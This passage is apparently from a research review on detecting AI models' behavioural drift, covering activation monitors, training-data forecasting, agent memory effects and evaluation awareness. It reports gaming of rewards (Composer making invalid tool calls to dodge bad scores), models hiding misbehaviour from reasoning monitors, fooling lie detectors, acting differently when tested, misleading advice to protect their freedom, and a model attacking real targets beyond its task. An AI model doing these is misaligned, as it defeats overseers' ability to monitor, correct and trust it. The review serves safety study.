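Nghiem and colleagues built a related monitor for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find the direction for harmlessness, they gave the model five system prompts telling it to be safe and five telling it to ignore safety. They combined each prompt with the same 30 questions and recorded the activations just before the model began to answer. This gave 150 recordings of each kind, which they averaged and subtracted:

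d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / |h⁺ − h⁻|

Here h⁺ is the average with the safe prompts and h⁻ the average with the unsafe ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If h⁺ is (4, 3) and h⁻ is (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and d is (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose that the model's average activation on a set of neutral questions is (2, 1) before fine-tuning and (1, 0) afterwards. Its position along the harmlessness direction was

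2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

and is now

1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

The model has therefore moved 1.4 units away from harmlessness. Nghiem and colleagues used 115 neutral questions and repeated the measurement every 10 training steps. They always took the directions from the original model, so slow changes could add up across measurements.

They then trained a random forest to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the real rate was above 6%. They tested this monitor on 468 checkpoints from four models and three data sets that were not used to train it. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones. A monitor based on a single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 but raised 64 false alarms. Training loss, the usual measure of how well training is going, missed 102.

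The monitor was much better at detecting misalignment than at predicting it. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The median warning time was zero. Its advantage is that each reading takes little compute, so a developer can take one often and run the full behavioural tests only after an alarm.

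Internal readings can give earlier warning when damage doesn't show in a model's answers. Kaplan applied Nghiem and colleagues' code to the models trained on medical advice. The readings shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, including at levels where the answers with reasoning on still looked normal.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that training data led to more malicious behaviour after fine-tuning when it pushed a model's internal state further in the "evil" direction.

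Almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, so a large shift is not always a bad sign. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), about half the length of a typical shift lay in a direction that all 24 fine-tuned models shared, regardless of which trait was trained. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either good or dangerous advice about extreme sports. For Llama, the good advice caused a shift 72% as large as the dangerous advice did, but almost no misalignment. The monitor could usually distinguish the two kinds of training by combining all seven traits.

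A monitor that Nghiem and colleagues calibrated on fine-tuning runs from a clean model failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration did not make it as reliable as it had been on clean starts. A company's monitor could therefore work well in the first round of fine-tuning and poorly in the third, when the company needs it most. Monitors also didn't always transfer to other models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterwards.

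### Forecasting failure from the training data

All these methods require some training to have taken place. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the damage before training began. Their forecaster takes a description of a model, a set of training data and a type of failure, such as deception, and estimates the probability that training on the data would make that failure meaningfully more common.

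Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 failure modes, including sycophancy, power-seeking, resisting shutdown, encouraging delusions and refusing harmless requests. Ten of the data sets each contain 1,000 examples of one subtle fault, such as flattering business advice. Six contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations, and in most of these sets 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples are faulty.

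To find the right answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, 20 times each. They counted a failure only if a model chose the bad option significantly more often and the increase was larger than harmless training normally caused in that model, so that ordinary drift did not count as failure.

The forecaster combines four signals:

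- how often this type of failure appeared in earlier training runs
- how consistently the data push towards it, as judged by a language model that inspects them
- the strongest push towards any of the 16 failures
- how often the model already chose the bad option before training

A logistic regression turns these into a probability. The researchers fitted it on the 12 weaker models, then tested it on the five strongest, using data sets left out of the fitting. Failures appeared in 95 of the 426 test cases.

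| Forecaster | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 |
| Open model fine-tuned for forecasting | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models asked directly | 0.653 |
| Guessing | 0.5 |
| Each model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

The best forecaster ranked a failure above a non-failure about 80% of the time. Its probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.134. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Always predicting 22%, the actual share of failures, is a stricter baseline and would score about 0.173.

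The forecaster is still too inaccurate to be the only check on training data. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures. If it were equally accurate on both, then in 1,000 cases with the original failure rate of about 22%, it would catch about 155 of 223 failures and raise about 235 false alarms. A developer could use it to decide which data to inspect more closely.

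Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, one of the two real collections. This reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions for all four models they tried. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The forecasts may therefore predict test answers better than behaviour in use.

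Unlike extrapolating a trend, this approach needs no earlier measurements of the model. It predicts damage from the data the model is about to be trained on, so it can warn of a sudden failure in the first round of fine-tuning. But companies that use another provider's model usually can't see that data, so they can't apply this approach.

The forecaster also predicts only one round, starting from a model that has not been fine-tuned in this way before. A company planning five rounds could forecast each one, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the rounds would not be independent, because each starts from a weaker model. If they were independent, and each had a 20% chance of causing a certain failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The forecaster's only measure of a model's weakness is how often the model chose the bad option before training, and this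 turned out to be a weak signal.

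## Agents that learn while they are in use

A company that fine-tunes a model can test the result of each round before deciding whether to release it. Some agents also change between tests, either because they save notes on past work and reuse them later or because their provider keeps retraining the model on what users do.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals and say they are security professionals, and many are. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object usually have a good reason, and it refuses less often. Nobody has attacked it or decided to make it less strict, but after six months the evaluators'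 report no longer describes its behaviour accurately.

Because CodeBot keeps learning, a report on it becomes less useful with every conversation, unlike a report on a frozen model. A busy CodeBot therefore needs retesting sooner than an idle one. The initiative calls for evaluators to state how long they expect their results to hold, and for companies to log what a model has learned in use.

### Memory can weaken refusals while the weights stay the same

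In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then put those strategies in its context and asked it for harmful code.

| Condition | Requests refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
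| With its saved strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With its saved strategies and a reminder that they are only for reference | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The weights were identical in all three conditions, so a safety test of the model alone would still have found a refusal rate of 99.4%. To detect the change, the company would have to test the agent together with its current memory.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The earlier test results showed no trend that would have predicted the change. A log of new memories would have recorded the cause,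 but someone would have had to recognise that one generous refund mattered.

The same researchers found a more gradual decline when a model changed its own weights. They let models invent programming problems and train on their own solutions for 200 steps, and measured safety every 10 steps. Safety fell steadily in the published curves, but the researchers had smoothed them, which can make a sudden drop look gradual. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

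Stored notes can change even when the agent learns nothing new. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising distorts them. For example, "prefers cheap flights if the times are convenient" might become "prefers cheap flights" and then "always book the cheapest flight". Such distortions can affect what an agent does as well as what it writes. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), every model tested made worse tool calls with biased memories than with neutral ones, even when the biased memories were only a small part of what the agent retrieved.

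### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already retrains its coding model, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes updates as often as every five hours. For each update, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, then runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the process.

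Composer therefore changes in batches, not during a conversation as CodeBot does, and Cursor can stop a bad version before release. But the schedule leaves little time for testing, and small losses can add up quickly. One version every five hours would mean 144 versions in 30 days. If Composer initially refused 95% of dangerous requests and that rate fell by 0.05 percentage points with each new version, it would refuse only 87.8% after 30 days.

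To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss from a single update, Cursor would have to send about three million dangerous requests to each of the two versions. Detecting the whole month's loss would take only about 230 requests to each version. Regular comparison with the approved version therefore matters even more on this schedule.

In a trial, the updates to Composer 1.5 increased the share of its edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These measures are useful, but they have the same weakness as ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings. A user who wants something dangerous may well send a dissatisfied message after a refusal, and training would then teach the model to refuse less.

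Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. A monitor that discarded the same examples would have missed those failures.

In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor's monitoring showed that the share of interactions with edits was falling, so Cursor changed the reward. The drift made Composer less useful, not less safe, but it resembles wear more closely than most changes in AI models do. The reward kept favouring questions over edits, so Cursor had reason to expect the decline to continue until it fixed the reward.

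### Control charts for agents that are supposed to learn

Comparing an agent with its approved version becomes harder when the agent is supposed to change. For example, an assistant should give today's share prices rather than last month's, so its answers will differ from those of the version the company tested.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in a simulation with five agents and 50 questions. The answers to 40 questions never changed. The other ten answers each had a 4% chance of changing each round, so they stayed correct for about 25 rounds on average. Each agent started with the answers to eight fixed questions and two changing ones, and received updates only for those two. It had to learn everything else by asking the other agents.

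Agents that kept the first answer they heard soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, which matches the two in ten for which they received updates. Agents that replaced old answers with newer ones did much better, so a monitor that stopped agents from learning would have made the system worse.

To monitor the group, the researchers reduced its behaviour in each round to one number:

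1. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. They measured how much the agents' answers differed from one another and from answers in other rounds.
3. They placed all the rounds along a line, so that rounds in which the group behaved similarly were close together.

A round's position on the line is its summary number. An alarm sounds when this number falls outside the limits

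average ± k × standard deviation

where the average and standard deviation come from a set of earlier rounds, the reference. The researchers' charts show limits at k = 2 and k = 3. They compared a fixed reference, rounds 100 to 300, with a moving one made up of the latest 200 rounds.

With the fixed reference, the summary number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning new answers. With the moving reference, the number mostly stayed within the limits.

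In a simplified example, the summary number averages 10 in the reference rounds, with a standard deviation of 1, and learning then raises the average by 0.01 per round. After 300 rounds the average is 13, which is the fixed upper limit at k = 3, so about half of the readings set off the alarm. The average of a moving reference also rises, staying only about 1 below the current average. The rise also increases the standard deviation of the readings in the reference to about 1.15. A typical new reading is therefore only 0.9 standard deviations above the reference average, however long the learning continues.

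But a moving reference can miss harmful change that is slow enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both allow all genuine learning and catch every kind of harmful drift.

A company could reduce this conflict by separating questions whose answers should stay the same from those whose answers should change. Whether an agent refuses to write malware should not depend on today's news, so the company can compare its responses to such requests with a fixed reference. For questions about things that change, such as prices, it can use a moving reference and check some of the answers against the facts.

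Helm and colleagues calculated each round's position using all the rounds, including later ones, which a live monitor could not do. The summary number also does not show which agent changed or whether the change was harmful.

### Changes that end with the session

An agent's behaviour can also shift within a single session as its context fills up with earlier work. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real coding sessions donated by programmers. At several points in each session, they copied the agent's context, asked the copy a question and then discarded it, so the test could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

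The questions were about the model itself, such as what its favourite programming language was. After the filler text, one model said it had no preferences, but after a long coding session it chose Python. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual reserve. In a comparison of 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, the average scores of 17 shifted by at least 0.3 points.

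Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. It also persisted through compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. Over 169 compactions, its size changed by an average of −0.03 points. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured.

The size of the shift is uncertain, because five judge models differed even on its direction. A stated preference for Python is harmless, so the study does not show that long sessions make agents less safe. But its method of questioning a copy of the agent would work equally well for studying refusals.

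A new session removes this shift, whereas changes in memory or weights persist.

| What has changed | Does a new session remove it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The current session's context | Yes | Start again, or try a reminder |
| Stored memory | No | Delete the harmful entries or restore an earlier copy |
| The model's weights | No | Restore an earlier version and lose what it has learned since |

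The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a company can delete a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights.

An operator can find out what kind of change has occurred by asking the same questions in a copy of the running session, a new session with memory and a new session without it. If only the copy gives unusual answers, the session's context is the likely cause. If the new session with memory does too, the cause is probably the memory. If all three do, the weights or the surrounding software have probably changed.

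### Whether agents fail more as they run longer

If every step has the same chance of success, r, and one mistake ruins the task, an agent completes a task of H steps with probability

success = r^H

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete 81% of four-step tasks but only 44% of 16-step tasks. It fails more often on long tasks even though its accuracy per step stays the same. If the agent were getting worse, its hazard rate, the chance that it makes its first mistake at the next step, would rise as it works.

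In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on a task in which an agent follows a chain of links. The agent sees each link only when it inspects the one before it, so it can't plan the route in advance.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
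| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Mittal writes that every model fell from near-perfect success to near zero. The table supports this for most models, but Llama 3.2 1B never succeeded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better at four steps than at two. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per result, so a difference of a few successes could be chance.

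Some completion rates fall too steeply as tasks get longer to be explained by a constant chance of failure at each step. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-step tasks but 13% of the 16-step tasks. If it had been equally reliable over the second eight steps, it would have completed 76% of the 16-step tasks (0.87 × 0.87).

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and treats this as a rising hazard. This is weaker evidence, because the average includes runs that have already gone wrong. If an agent had a constant hazard of 5% per step and never recovered from its first mistake, its average accuracy in 15-step runs would still fall from 86% in the first five steps to 51% in the last five.

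In Mittal's other tasks, success fell faster as tasks got longer when the software trimmed the agent's history, probably because the agent lost track of its earlier work.

All nine models are old or small by current standards, so these failure rates are weak evidence about the newest agents. Recordings collected by Ding and colleagues show that programmers already use agents in sessions of thousands of steps. In a larger test, *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models attempted tasks of four lengths in 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, but was 52.1% on very long ones. The long tasks may have been harder or easier per step than the short ones, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of running time.

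### The debate over a constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then have a half-life, falling by half each time the task length grows by a fixed amount. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This rule fitted results from a large set of software and research tasks quite well.

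In February 2026, Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the Weibull distribution and found a falling hazard (β below 1) for every AI model. Typical values of β were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

For an agent or person with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, these values imply the following success rates:

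| Time a person needs for the task | β = 1 (constant hazard) | β = 0.6 (typical AI model) | β = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A falling hazard improves the forecast for long tasks but worsens it for short ones. The agent would reach 99% reliability on tasks that take a person 52 seconds if the hazard were constant, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if it fell (β = 0.6). Ord notes that another curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and predicts 99% reliability on tasks about 20 times as long. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

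Data on long tasks are scarce. The research group METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises the more basic objection that comparing different tasks can't show how the hazard changes within one task. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance for a hard one, it would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 21% of four-hour tasks and 8% of eight-hour tasks. These figures are close to the β = 0.6 column, although the hazard is constant within every task. The same effect made the mixed group of well-tested and badly tested chatbots appear to grow safer with age. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

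If the hazard really falls during a task, a person supervising the agent could check it less often once the first hour has gone well. But the fall may only reflect differences between tasks, in which case an agent on a hard task is as likely to fail in its fourth hour as in its first. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by running the same task many times and recording when each run goes wrong.

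The hazard also depends on what has already happened in the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a coding agent using GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. But an agent can recover, unlike a worn bearing. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending the run at each later step. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, about 60% do. Checking the agent's work during the run could therefore help more than precisely forecasting when it will fail.

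The pattern also differs between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a simulated test of patience in which a model had to wait without eating something. GPT-4o mini's hazard was low and nearly flat. Qwen3-235B mostly gave in during the first two or three simulated minutes. Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked at the start and again after minute 14. An operator who used GPT-4o mini's curve to supervise Llama 3.1 8B would be unprepared for the late failures.

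Most of these studies count unfinished tasks but not harmful acts. An agent that finishes a task by exceeding its authority would count as a success, so their curves can't show whether long runs make agents more dangerous.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a health indicator for groups of agents that work together over many interactions. The Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures in four groups of three. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, and the index is

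ASI = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

where each term is the average of its three measures. Response consistency includes whether agents give similar answers to equivalent requests, and coordination includes how often they agree. The behavioural boundaries are the length of answers, the appearance of new kinds of errors and how often people have to step in. The first 20 interactions serve as the reference. The software calculates the index over 50 interactions at a time and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

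Rath simulated 847 workflows and did not measure a deployed system. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifted agents completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

The simulated decline also speeds up. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Ding and colleagues measured something narrower, but in their real sessions the change came early and did not grow.

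The index could still be useful if its measures predicted failures in real systems, but the alarm would need a different design. If all three measures of behavioural boundaries fell to zero while the other nine stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80 and no alarm would sound. The agents could be making new kinds of errors and need constant human correction, and still be rated stable. A separate limit for each measure would catch this.

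## When the measurement changes along with the model

Wear in a bearing does not normally affect the vibration sensor, so a given reading means the same thing all year. Tests of an AI model's behaviour are less independent of the model. Developers may use a test in training, the model may recognise it, and the judge model that scores the answers may itself be updated. A health indicator can then stay flat or improve while the model's behaviour gets worse.

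### The alignment drift hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) describes an extreme version of this problem. Under its "alignment drift hypothesis", a system that starts out aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, such as rounds of training or changes in its memory. This would happen even if developers selected for alignment each time, as long as they relied on fixed and imperfect measures.

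In their scenario, agents' values shift as their memories grow. Developers retrain an agent whenever a lie detector, a tool that looks for signs of deception, flags it. Retrained agents eventually drift again, but developers never retrain the ones the detector misses, so hidden misalignment accumulates.

Suppose 10% of a company's aligned agents become misaligned each month. The detector catches nine in ten of these, and the company replaces them with aligned agents. The rest stay in use because the detector keeps missing them. After 69 months, half of all the agents are misaligned. Over the same period, the share of agents that set off the detector each month falls from 9% to 4.5%, because fewer aligned agents are left to drift. If the company judged safety by the number of alarms, it would conclude that its agents had become safer.

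Clymer and colleagues compare an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. Concentrated heat is an unusual arrangement, and random motion spreads it out unless a burner keeps supplying more. They also point to a familiar problem with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A language model trained too long against a fixed reward model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws, for example by using words that happen to score well, so researchers limit the number of training steps.

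### Why drift might favour hidden misalignment

Clymer and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the pot argument. Misalignment that escapes every detector is also an unusual arrangement, so random changes should disrupt it too. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if that state were easier to enter than to leave.

One possible reason is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. Clymer and colleagues break this "counting argument" into three claims:

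1. Far more settings of a model's weights produce hidden misalignment than produce alignment.
2. Training can move a model from alignment to hidden misalignment without making it score worse along the way.
3. After many training steps, a model is more likely to end up in the larger group of settings, wherever it started.

If 99 times as many settings produced hidden misalignment as produced alignment, and training moved freely among all of them, a model would eventually be misaligned about 99% of the time. But if every route between the two groups lowered the model's score, training would push it back, and the larger number of misaligned settings might never matter. Clymer and colleagues knew of no experiments that had tested the three claims.

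### A population of drifting agents

To estimate how fast drift might happen, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, all aligned at first. Each agent had its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment was either always or never detectable. The simulation removed detectably misaligned agents and replaced them with aligned ones whose traits came from the current population.

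Alignment fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling lowered alignment by about the same amount. The decline slowed because selection removed many of the agents that drifted quickly. After 10 steps, most of the remaining agents took more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, most took more than 20.

A logarithmic decline is easy to misjudge from early readings. Suppose a population's alignment falls by 5 percentage points each time the number of steps doubles. It falls 5 points between steps 10 and 20, and a straight line through those readings predicts a 50-point loss from step 10 to step 110. The actual loss doesn't reach 50 points until step 10,240.

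The speed also depended heavily on the starting population. When fewer agents had a very low chance of drifting, much more misalignment built up before the decline slowed. The model therefore gives a possible shape for the decline, but can't show whether real drift would take weeks or centuries.

### A detector that training makes unreliable

The other toy model has four parameters: capability, alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a detector. Training rewards capability and a high detector reading, where

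reading = min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise)

The noise is a random factor that averages 1, so if alignment is 0.8 and the bias is 0.1, the average reading is about 0.9. Training also occasionally makes the model slightly less aligned.

Suppose alignment starts at 1, the bias at 0, and there is no noise. A nudge lowers alignment to 0.98, so the reading drops to 0.98. Raising the bias improves the reading just as much as raising alignment does, so training raises both by 0.01. The reading returns to 1, but alignment is only 0.99. After 50 rounds, alignment is 0.5, the bias is 0.5, and the reading is still 1.

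Noise can increase the bias even without these nudges. A perfectly aligned model sometimes gets a low reading by chance, and training responds partly by raising the bias.

The result changes if bias reduces capability. A lie detector might rely on internal features that the model also needs for reasoning, so a change that fooled the detector could make the model worse at programming. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero, and they conclude that a large enough penalty would keep the model aligned. Researchers can't determine the size of this penalty from a toy model, so they would have to measure it for each real detector.

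### Tests on real models

Clymer and colleagues also ran two small experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of ordinary instructions that neither rewards nor discourages misalignment. They gave it simulated emails that made it choose between protecting itself and either obeying the law or being honest. In one email, a policy team wanted technical arguments about a proposed law requiring off-switches for AI, and the model could give an honest assessment or a misleading one that protected its own freedom.

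Llama showed little drift, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell again. Neither pattern fits the hypothesis, and the researchers called the results mixed and inconclusive. The experiments tested only whether models drift when nobody selects for alignment. They did not test whether selection with imperfect measures eventually fails.

Other evidence is also mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. Most known misbehaviour resembled characters from the training data or habits that training had rewarded, rather than goals that had arisen by chance. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis was "probably false" for the agents of 2025 but might fit more powerful ones better. A reader replied that damage to a model's fine-tuning would be less likely to give it new goals than to return it to its behaviour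 before fine-tuning, which might be bad but incoherent.

The narrower claim that training can spoil a measure has better support. Clymer and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against lie detectors made the detectors less effective. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model during training whenever another model found misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving, but its reasoning began to look innocent. A count of suspicious reasoning would have fallen, making the training appear to have worked.

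### Keeping some indicators out of training

A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training. The drawback is that the developer may know about a fault but be unable to train on the most direct measure of it. In April 2025, OpenAI instead used thumbs-up ratings both to train ChatGPT and to judge the result.

Keeping a test out of the training data isn't enough if developers keep retraining until the model passes. Suppose a faulty version has a 10% chance of passing a reserved test. If a developer tries 20 faulty versions and releases the first that passes, the chance of releasing one is

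1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The developer therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or keep further tests for the final version.

Internal readings such as persona vectors could serve as reserved indicators, but only for someone with access to the weights. Almost any fine-tuning shifts these readings, so the developer also needs readings from harmless fine-tuning for comparison.

### Models that recognise a test

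Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real conversations and coding sessions. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best.

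A model's ability to recognise tests can distort results in either direction. The model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. This ability can also change during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

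Suppose a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests when it doesn't recognise a test and 2% when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

If the model later recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, although its behaviour in real use is unchanged. Even if its compliance in real use had doubled to 20%, the test would show only 5.6%, which looks like an improvement. No change-point method can correct this, because the readings are wrong.

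The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem in 2026. In a cybersecurity test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to its task. To find out how common such behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% or fewer.

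That looks like a large safety improvement, but the newer Anthropic models also recognised the purpose of the test much more often. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the fall came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

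GPT-6 Astra posed the opposite problem. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because the attacks went beyond the limits of the task and some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

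Asking a model what it would consider harmful is not a reliable substitute for watching it work. The researchers gave Mythos 5 increasing evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked, it increasingly answered that an attack would cause harm, but when it resumed the task it attacked in every sample. Even when its summary of earlier work included an explicit instruction, added by the researchers, not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. An indicator based only on its answers would have missed this behaviour.

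But recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims need to specify which kind of awareness was measured. In Kaplan's experiments, two judge models rated the questions as very test-like (6 out of 7 on average), but the most test-like questions about self-interest showed no more or less drift than the others. The models tested were small and had no reason to hide the change, so a more strategic model might behave differently.

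*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A company tracking drift should at least measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and treat a large change in that rate as a change in the measurement.

### Tests that resemble real use

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed four models in simulated work as coding assistants inside an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. Such tests take much more work to build than a list of questions, and developers may have to replace them as models improve.

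Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for the July test, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A sealed simulation prevents such effects but gives the model more chances to notice that something is artificial.

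Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use. This makes tests harder for the model to recognise, but it gives less control than a fixed set because users' questions change over time. It also requires access to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems, and an outside tester may be unable to get that access.

### When the judge model changes

Even if the tested model behaves naturally, its score can change because the judge has changed. Suppose a company replaces a judge that detected every case of flattery with one that detects two-thirds. If flattery rises from 10% to 15% of a chatbot's answers in the same month, the measured rate stays at 10% and the drift goes unnoticed.

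*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in models that grade essays. All five changed how strictly the models graded, but the direction and size of the change varied, even within one company's models.

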